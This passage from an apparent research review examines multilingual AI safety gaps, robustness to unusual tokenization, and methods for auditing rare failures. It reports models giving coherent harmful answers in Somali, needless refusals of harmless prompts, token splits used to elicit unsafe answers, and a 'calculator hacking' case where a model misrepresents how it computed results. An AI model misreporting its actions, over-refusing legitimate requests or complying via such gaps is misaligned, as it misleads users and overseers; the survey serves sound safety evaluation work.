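Llama almost never refused harmful requests in Somali, mostly because it gave nonsense instead. It did just as badly on harmless requests, so the main problem is a pretraining gap rather than lost safety training. Aya complied with 17% of the harmful requests in English and 4% in Somali. The Somali rate was lower only because Aya hardly ever gave a usable answer in that language.

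Gemma is the more worrying case, even though its refusals dropped the least. It was the best at Somali, and nine of its ten harmful answers were coherent Somali passages, compared with none of the 20 from the other three models. This fits the idea that a post-training gap is dangerous only where the model is capable, but nine answers from one model are not much evidence.

Aya also refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets had different labellers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Aya's refusals in Somali seem to have had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

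### Differences between models in twelve Indic languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found very large differences between models in how safely they answered prompts in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. This suggests that thin coverage of a language is not the main cause of unsafe answers, because different models should then have trouble with the same languages to a broadly similar degree. Native speakers translated 500 prompts, a quarter of them harmless, into each language. GPT-4o then judged 60,000 answers from ten models, labelling 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous.

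On the same prompts in the same languages, the unsafe rate was 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.3% for Llama 4, compared with 45.5% for Mistral 7B and 49.5% for Qwen1.5 7B. These rates include the harmless prompts, so they are not comparable with rates from tests that use only harmful requests. The safest models were generally newer and larger, and their developers may also have done more safety training in these languages, so the cause of the difference is unclear from this comparison.

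Some models also refused many harmless prompts. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, the highest rate in the study. A developer who looked only at refusals of harmful requests could mistake this for caution.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers received the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. A different label in just one language is enough to fail this test, so even a fairly consistent model would score low. If a model's answer to a prompt had an 85% chance of getting the usual label in each language, independently of the others, all 12 would get that label only 0.85¹², or 14%, of the time. The study's separate consistency scores for individual models run from 58% to 85%, so these must use a looser measure.

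Part of the inconsistency may come from the test itself. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri capped every answer at 200 tokens, and their guidelines for human annotators class incomplete answers as ambiguous. Tokenizers often split Indic scripts into many more tokens than English, so the same cap allows a much shorter answer. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had especially high rates of ambiguous answers, and the cap may have cut some of those answers off.

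The study checked for tokenizer problems by counting "unknown" tokens, which stand for text a tokenizer can't represent, and found none. But it used two tokenizers that none of the ten models use, and unknown tokens are a poor measure of these problems. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) explains that a tokenizer able to fall back on single bytes never needs an unknown token. The small model TinyLlama has an unknown rate of 0.0% in Odia, yet 93.6% of the tokens its tokenizer produces in Odia carry no lexical content, and the text can become 17 times longer.

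### Developers' own multilingual tests

Developers' reports suggest that a model can behave consistently across widely used languages. Cohere tested its model Command A for safety and needless refusals in nine languages, using machine-translated prompts that annotators had corrected. *Command A* (2025) reports that no competing model beat Cohere's on both measures in Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean or Arabic.

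*Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall. It describes the differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian as minimal. The model refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so the high rate didn't come from refusing indiscriminately.

Topic affected the failure rate far more than language did. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added to the evaluation, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5%. The summary does not include a reason, so this may have nothing to do with thin training, but it shows that a model can be consistent across languages and still have a large gap elsewhere.

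All seven languages Anthropic tested have a great deal of text online. The results are good evidence that safety training can generalise among such languages, or that Anthropic trained the model in all of them. They provide little evidence about safety in languages with much less text online, such as Somali or Odia.

### Errors in translation and automated judging

Measured differences in safety between languages are often small enough that errors in the test could explain them. A translated prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful. In the institutes' exercise, the Cantonese annotators judged answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright violation with a poem by T. S. Eliot, but his work had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with it would not have been a violation.

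Automated checks of translations can introduce errors. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had a language model check whether partly translated requests kept their original meaning. The model also rejected 24 unaltered English copyright requests. None of the 28 copyright requests that reached this stage made it into the final analysis, so the filtering removed an entire category of harm.

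Judging the answers is even harder. In the exercise by Vij and colleagues, the automated judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. These errors make a model look safer than it is. They are also as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so the comparison would have meant little without the human labels.

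Many studies report agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *IndicSafe*, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.64 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.67 among the annotators. For comparison, if two judges agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. GPT-4o was therefore nearly as consistent with the annotators as they were with each other, but both sets of labels are quite noisy.

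A second automated judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used two automated judges to label refusals in English and five Indic languages, and the judges agreed well in all six (κ of at least 0.86). Native speakers also agreed with the main judge in four of the Indic languages, but in Telugu κ was only 0.56, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Errors on a few prompts can therefore distort the result for a whole language, even when the automated judges agree.

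The choice of evaluator can also change the measured gap in refusals between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared refusals of unsafe prompts in ten African languages and in English. A baseline evaluator detected few refusals in most of the African languages and more in English. The paper's own evaluator also found a gap, but it detected more refusals in the African languages than the baseline did, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

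Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. When Zhou and colleagues compared two automated judges with human labels on 185 answers, both judges were better at identifying refusals than unsafe help. The refusal gaps in these studies are therefore probably more reliable than the unsafe rates, even though the unsafe rates matter more for safety.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) studies whether models tell users what they want to hear. It compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of using free-form answers, so bad grammar doesn't affect the score. But a model that doesn't understand the question will still produce probabilities, and these may look like a preference.

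### Familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

Another way to study unfamiliar input is to split ordinary text into tokens in an unusual way, as Tang and colleagues did to repair glitch tokens. This leaves the text unchanged, which avoids the translation problem. Unusual splits are almost absent from most models' training. If rarity alone caused failure, a model should be nearly unable to read a text full of them.

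It isn't. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English. They split the text at random into smaller tokens than usual, and in a separate test into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages on six benchmarks. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept:

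| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Splitting text into unfamiliar tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama normally reads long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

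Post-training seems to make the models robust to unusually split text. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models text split into characters, the models wrote garbled sentences full of misspellings such as "haviin gauests". Yet both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama could repeat more than 90% of words split in unusual ways. Both failed to tell these words from real misspellings, choosing correctly between two options about half the time.

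Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model understands the text but treats it as containing typos and continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Llama model with various parts of the usual procedure removed, and scored each version by the share of words in its answers that appeared on a list of common English words. The version trained with the normal procedure scored 0.79. The version trained without the template that separates the user's message from the reply scored 0.07.

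This result is some of the best evidence that a gap in post-training need not cause a failure. Nobody trained these models to answer oddly split text, but they had learned a general habit of replying to a user, and it carried over to this text. The result also fits the Opus 5 episode, in which the model seemed to stop distinguishing the user's text from its own.

Models handle unusual token splits less well outside English. Llama 3.1 8B lost 12% of its score in Zheng and colleagues' English tests and 24% in Ghosh and Jyothi's multilingual tests, although the benchmarks also differed. Ghosh and Jyothi present fine-tuning on many different splits of English questions as a remedy, but it did not make Qwen3 less sensitive to random splits in the other languages. Accuracy rose just as much on normally split text, and in their best version random splits still lowered the score by 8.6%, compared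 with 8.5% before fine-tuning.

Neither study measured whether the models would still refuse harmful requests. Both cite work showing that deliberately chosen splits can lead to unsafe answers in English, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse such requests. How ordinary, accidental splits affect refusals remains unknown.

### Unlikely pairs of well-trained tokens

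Some unfamiliar combinations cause severe failures, even when training covered each part well. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers tokens that contain only part of a character. Computers store most Japanese characters as three bytes, and BPE sometimes merges bytes across the boundary between two characters. A token may then end with the first two bytes of a character, and the next token has to start with the third.

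Jang and colleagues paired such tokens so that the result was valid text but mixed two scripts, which made the pair very unlikely to occur in training. They used only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, as ranked by Land and Bartolo's indicators. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with similar rankings. A pair counted as a failure if the model couldn't repeat it in response to any of four prompts:

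| Model | Unlikely pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Same text as the unlikely pairs, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column shows that in four of the five models, the same text caused fewer failures when the split fell between characters, so the strange text itself was not the main problem. The new split removed nearly all the failures in Llama and Mistral Nemo, even though the tokenizer would never produce it. It did not reduce failures in Command R, and Jang and colleagues couldn't explain why.

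The complete-token pairs also show that rarity alone doesn't make models fail to repeat a pair. Two complete tokens chosen only for their rank will seldom have appeared side by side in training, yet most models repeated almost all of these pairs. A complete token means much the same whatever follows it, but half a character means little without the other half, so the model depends on combinations it has seen.

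A survey of single tokens would miss this kind of undertrained region, because each token looks normal. The pairs are also too numerous to test routinely. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 71,000 valid pairs of incomplete tokens, and Command R's allows nearly 1.5 million. As in other repetition tests, the failures are copying errors, and the study didn't test whether the pairs affect refusals.

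### Which factors predict failure

The best-supported predictor of whether a model's abilities hold up is how similar the input is to text that training covered well. Zheng and colleagues found that scores fell steadily as they split text into smaller pieces. In Ghosh and Jyothi's tests, Llama lost 24% of its score when text was split at random and 41% when it was split into single characters. When they allowed only splits with about as many tokens as usual, accuracy on one benchmark fell by an average of about 3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for unrestricted splits in what appears to be the same model. Extra tokens and unfamiliar boundaries therefore both seem to lower accuracy.

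Models are also more likely to fail on unusual splits of text that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces, though how much more likely varies greatly by language. In Ghosh and Jyothi's statistical model, each extra token per word in English is associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a correct answer under unusual splits. In Basque and Italian, the odds are only about 13% lower. The study didn't isolate the causes of these correlations.

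A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. Qwen3 normally splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible splits, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma 3. Random splits lowered Qwen3's accuracy only from 54.3% to 52.6%, largely because it had so few other ways to split the text. Gemma 3's accuracy fell more but was still higher than Qwen3's.

Model size has a modest effect. Random splits lowered Qwen3 4B's score by 14.6% in reading comprehension and 21.1% in mathematics, and Qwen3 14B's by 10.8% and 16.2%, so a model more than three times as large lost about a quarter less. Differences between model families are much greater. OLMo 2 7B lost four times as much of its score as Qwen2.5 7B. In Somali, Gemma 2 9B refused 60% of harmful requests, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 7%. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its size, at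 least within this range.

The role of data volume is the hardest to judge, because none of these studies counted how much text in each language the models were trained on. Researchers mostly rely on rough labels such as "low-resource". Models handled unusual splits well in English and French but badly in Basque, as one would expect if more data helps. But Gemma 3 also did badly in Dutch and Swedish, which have far more text online than Basque.

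The risk of unsafe answers may rise and then fall as a model gets more training data in a language. With almost no text in the language, the model produces nonsense, and with plenty of both ordinary text and safety training, it reliably refuses harmful requests. In between, it has learned to write the language but its refusals haven't fully carried over, as in Gemma's coherent Somali answers. To test this, a developer could train copies of one model with different amounts of ordinary text and safety data in a single language, then count unsafe answers, needless refusals and nonsense separately.

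## Auditing what training and testing have reached

Developers can learn about inputs too rare to appear in a safety evaluation by extrapolating from the near-failures they see. They can also check which tokens, features or topics are missing from their data, and then test those directly.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers in *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

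(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves rates up to about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a service answering a billion similar requests would give 300,000 unsafe answers.

Most published safety tests are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520. The table gives the chance that a model passes without a single failure:

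| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues that small tests are still informative about common failures. If a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

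These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. People who build benchmarks tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat those prompts alike. If prompts come in groups of *m*, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

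Making a test bigger doesn't help if it still leaves out the inputs that matter. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one kind of input puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is reason to expect the two to be alike. By one measure, prompts in two popular benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user messages. This comparison covers only ordinary users, and the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely.

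### An example with rare tokens

Suppose a model has 500 badly trained tokens, and each appears once per billion tokens of text. An evaluation of 5 million tokens would contain about 2.5 appearances (500 × 5 million / 1 billion), leaving more than 99% of them untested. A trillion tokens of use would contain 500,000 appearances.

A developer might learn nothing even from the two or three appearances in the evaluation. If they all fell in harmful requests, and the model answered 23.4% of those requests unsafely, the average rate in the GlitchPatch experiments, these tokens would cause about 0.6 unsafe answers. A developer who saw one would have little reason to blame a token.

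The main difficulty is finding the undertrained region. If the tester already knew which tokens to try, then at the same unsafe rate, just 12 harmful requests containing them would have a 96% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer.

Statistical methods can bound the possible size of an unseen region. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) derives limits on how common any category missing from a sample could be. A developer might use such a limit to decide when to stop collecting prompts, but can't use it to identify the missing category.

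### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make their tests more representative by taking them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves.

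The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

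For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were overall no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of the large errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

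Replay can't measure very rare behaviour, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method would catch something like the Opus 5 episode only if users sent unfinished messages often enough.

Williams and colleagues' sample also excluded conversations with file attachments, as well as traffic from OpenAI's programming agent and its interface for software developers. Unusual data formats are probably more common in this excluded data than in ordinary chat, so this kind of replay could miss some of the most likely post-training gaps.

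### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A model's replies vary from run to run, so even a request it almost always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. It shows how close each request came to causing a failure, even if every reply in the test was safe.

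Their method forecasts how high this probability will be for the riskiest request in a much larger deployment. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

If *S* is the share of requests that score above ψ, then extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores

log *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest one by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 0.001% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. The factor is then 0.6, and the forecast continues as follows:

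| Number of requests | −log *p* of the riskiest request | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a larger deployment will include a request that gets a harmful answer about one time in 12.

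Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

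Small risks also add up. If the requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If 100,000 independent requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The forecast assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, which is its weak point for undertrained regions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks, because the straight line then describes only the ordinary inputs. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the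 forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

A better formula may not solve this, because a model's behaviour on common inputs may reveal too little about its behaviour on rare ones to predict it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest risks continue the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the fine-tuning repeatedly compares forecasts with results on a larger set of inputs, so someone must still supply rare examples.

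### Estimating the chance of one rare output

Other methods estimate how often a model will produce a particular output when its inputs come from a precisely defined source. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) did this for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers so that they could check the estimates by running each model on more than 4 billion random inputs. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs.

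One approach, *importance sampling*, oversamples inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for the oversampling. If *p*(*x*) is an input's normal probability and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered sample, each triggering input counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output, and the altered sample makes those inputs 10,000 times as likely. About one run in 100 then triggers the output, and each of those runs counts as 1/10,000, which gives the correct rate of one in a million.

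The other approach estimates how likely an output is without having to find an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the model's final activation on each run into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield over 4 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the output.

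Importance sampling was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs it often fails to find any trigger and returns an estimate of zero. A safety team could easily mistake that for evidence that the model is safe. Parulekar and Liu's alternative works through a series of easier steps inside the model's activations, much as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. Whether it beat Wu and Hilton's second approach depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

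All of this concerns single tokens from small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends importance sampling to whole replies. The method steers the model towards unsafe behaviour, samples replies from the steered model, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to a given request. This could estimate how dangerous a request containing a glitch token is, but someone has to choose the request.

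The choice of inputs matters just as much in Wu and Hilton's setting. They propose a source of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything that might occur in deployment. In their experiments, however, they mostly drew tokens in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text or code, so undertrained tokens would hardly ever appear. Drawing every token in the vocabulary equally often would fix that, but the inputs would be gibberish. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists the need for an explicit, reproducible source of inputs as one of the main difficulties in this kind of work.

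### Searching the training text

The most direct way to find undertrained tokens is to count them in the training text. One pass through the tokenized text counts every token in a vocabulary of 200,000. Longer strings are harder to check because there are far too many to count in advance.

The search engine infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, can count how often a string of any length occurs in trillions of tokens within a fraction of a second. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a string are next to each other. To count them, the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion tokens.

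OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses this kind of index to find long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It highlights these passages and shows the documents that contain them. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data is public.

Text search could detect gaps in post-training, which embedding indicators usually can't. A researcher could pick a string that is typical of a data format and count how often it appears in the pretraining text and in the refusal examples. If it were common in the pretraining text but absent from the refusal examples, the format would be a good candidate for a safety test, though refusal may generalise to it anyway.

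A search for exact strings also misses paraphrases, and it is hard to say how many occurrences are enough. The poisoning experiments needed only 250 documents, but ordinary documents use a string less consistently, so training might require far more of them.

The greatest obstacle is that outsiders can't search text that developers keep private. A developer could publish a table of token counts, like the one OLMo's developers provided for Land and Bartolo, without releasing any text. For a closed model, such a table would be far more informative than guessing which tokens to try.

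### Feature Activation Coverage

Counting internal features instead of strings avoids the problem of paraphrases, since different wordings of an idea tend to activate the same feature. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, developed a measure called Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) to find out what a set of post-training examples leaves out. (They are a different group from the one that tested GPT-4 for glitch tokens.)

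FAC needs a sparse autoencoder and a large reference collection that represents the task. A language model first reads descriptions of the autoencoder's features and picks out those relevant to the task. *F*(*P*) is the set of relevant features that at least one text in the reference collection activates, and *F*(*Q*) is the same for the training examples. Coverage is then the ratio of their sizes:

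FAC = |*F*(*Q*)| / |*F*(*P*)|

Suppose the reference collection activates eight relevant features, including one for burglary and one for cheating in exams. If the training examples activate six of them, FAC is 0.75, and the two missing features show what kinds of example to add.

The ratio can overstate coverage, because the formula doesn't require the two sets to overlap. If the training examples activated five of the eight features, plus three relevant ones that the reference collection never activated, FAC would be 8/8, or 1, even though three of the original eight were still missing. An audit should therefore report the missing features themselves, which Li and colleagues also calculate.

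FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on a toxic message detection task. This could be because better datasets happen to be more varied, but Li and colleagues also changed coverage directly by generating examples for 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing features. Performance rose each time, even when the total number of examples stayed at 200. Their full method raised the detection score from 39.0% to 62.6%, compared with 58.8% for the best rival method.

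This is good evidence that filling gaps in feature coverage helps a model learn a task. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because recognising a toxic message is different from refusing a harmful request. The experiments also did not compare how often the model responded unsafely to inputs that activate covered features and to inputs that activate missing ones.

FAC's feature selection could also exclude features that matter for undertrained regions. For the toxicity task, the language model rejected a feature for the word "According" as irrelevant. It would probably also reject a feature for an obscure file format, even though refusal training might have missed harmful requests in that format. A safety audit would need to keep features that describe a message's form as well as its topic.

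FAC also treats a single activation as coverage, so a feature that appears in one training example counts as much as one that appears in thousands. And it can't detect anything missing from the reference collection or from the autoencoder's dictionary, which tends to leave out rare features.

### Concepts that benchmarks leave out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to tests instead of training data. They run benchmark questions through a model, record which entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary activate, and calculate each entry's average activation per token. A concept's coverage in a benchmark is its total activation divided by the average total for all concepts, so a value of 1 means average coverage and a value near 0 means the benchmark hardly covers the concept.

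They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, and found 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, that none of the benchmarks covered. Nine of the ten each missed at least 30% of the dictionary. Many of the gaps were sensible, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover recipes. Others involved the assistant's own conduct, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information.

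The method identified compilers and computer security as badly underrepresented in SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability built from 12 software projects. None of the 12 is a compiler or a security tool, which suggests that the method finds real gaps.

The same activations can show where a model does badly. If *sᵢ* is the strength of a concept in question *i*, and *mᵢ* is the model's score on that question, the model's score for the concept is

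(sum of *mᵢsᵢ*) / (sum of *sᵢ*)

Suppose a concept has strengths of 3, 1 and 0 in three questions, and the model gets only the first wrong. Its score for the concept is (0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.25, although it answered two of the three questions correctly.

Some of Llama's lowest scores were for concepts described as politely rejecting inappropriate requests and maintaining professional boundaries. The low scores mean that Llama did badly on questions that activated these concepts, perhaps because those questions were hard. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a weak concept from a difficult question. The scores probably aren't evidence of a safety failure, because the ten benchmarks cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, and none tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

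The scores hardly changed when the team repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. An autoencoder from a different model produced similar themes but divided them into different concepts. Neither check addresses concepts that no autoencoder's dictionary contains.

For safety, it would be more relevant to apply the coverage measure to collections of harmful requests. Concepts that are common in real conversations but absent from those collections would be natural places to look for gaps in post-training.

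### Neuron coverage and its critics

The practice of measuring how much of a network the tests reach comes from software engineering. Programmers often check what share of a program's lines their tests run, since a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues adapted this to neural networks in DeepXplore. Their measure, *neuron coverage*, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised coverage and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors.

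The analogy with program code is loose because a faulty line does the same wrong thing whenever it runs under the same conditions, whereas a neuron takes part in many different calculations. A network can fail on an unusual combination of neurons even if ordinary tests have activated each one many times. The same is true of tokens, as the unlikely pairs of incomplete tokens showed.

In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues studied whether higher neuron coverage leads to better tests. They generated images designed to increase coverage and found that these exposed fewer faults and looked less natural. DeepXplore's success may therefore have come more from its search for disagreements than from coverage.

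Researchers have since tried coverage measures on language models. In a study presented in 2025, Shide Zhou and colleagues found that jailbreaks and ordinary questions activate noticeably different neurons. This could help detect jailbreaks or choose varied tests, but it doesn't show that a test suite with higher coverage finds more unsafe behaviour.

The feature-based measures from 2026 are easier to interpret than neuron counts, but neither Li and colleagues nor Bohacek and colleagues measured whether tests written to fill gaps in coverage expose more failures than the same number of ordinary tests. Neuron coverage failed on this point, and the newer measures still need to be checked for it.

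### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers must name large public datasets, describe other sources, such as licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the internet domains from which they collected the most material. For most companies, the list must cover the top 10% of domains by volume. The summary also gives the size of the training data in broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text.

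The template's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests, so developers have to report sources but not counts. A summary that lists reddit.com wouldn't show whether the developer kept the r/counting threads that produced " SolidGoldMagikarp", or how often the name appeared. Many rare strings come from the other 90% of domains, which developers don't have to list. The summary covers post-training as well as pretraining, but it doesn't show which languages or formats the refusal examples included.

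An auditor could use the summary to form a hypothesis, for example that a model saw few texts in a certain language, but would need the counts, the weights or a great many tests to confirm it.

### Comparing the audits

| Audit | What it needs | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety test | Prompts and a judge | The unsafe rate on those prompts | Failures much rarer than 3/*n*, and other kinds of input |
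| Replayed conversations | Recent user traffic | How often known misbehaviour will occur in similar use | Behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and new uses |
| Forecasting from elicitation probabilities | Output probabilities, or many replies to each request | The highest risk to expect in a larger deployment | Rare kinds of input that the test lacks |
| Low-probability estimation | A precisely defined source of inputs and, usually, the weights | The chance of a chosen output | Inputs outside that source; most tests so far used tiny models |
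| Embedding indicators | The weights | Tokens that pretraining probably missed | Most post-training gaps |
| Token counts and text search | The full training text | How often a token or string appeared at each stage | Paraphrases, and how much exposure is enough |
| Feature Activation Coverage | A sparse autoencoder, the training examples and a reference collection | Relevant features that the examples never activate | Features missing from the dictionary or the reference collection |
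| Competency-gap analysis | A sparse autoencoder, benchmark questions and the model's scores | Concepts that benchmarks omit or that go with low scores | Concepts missing from the dictionary; it can mistake hard questions for weak concepts |
| Neuron coverage | The weights and a set of test inputs | The share of neurons that the tests activate | Unusual combinations of neurons |
| EU public summary | Only the published document | The main sources and approximate size of the training data | Counts, smaller websites and the content of refusal training |
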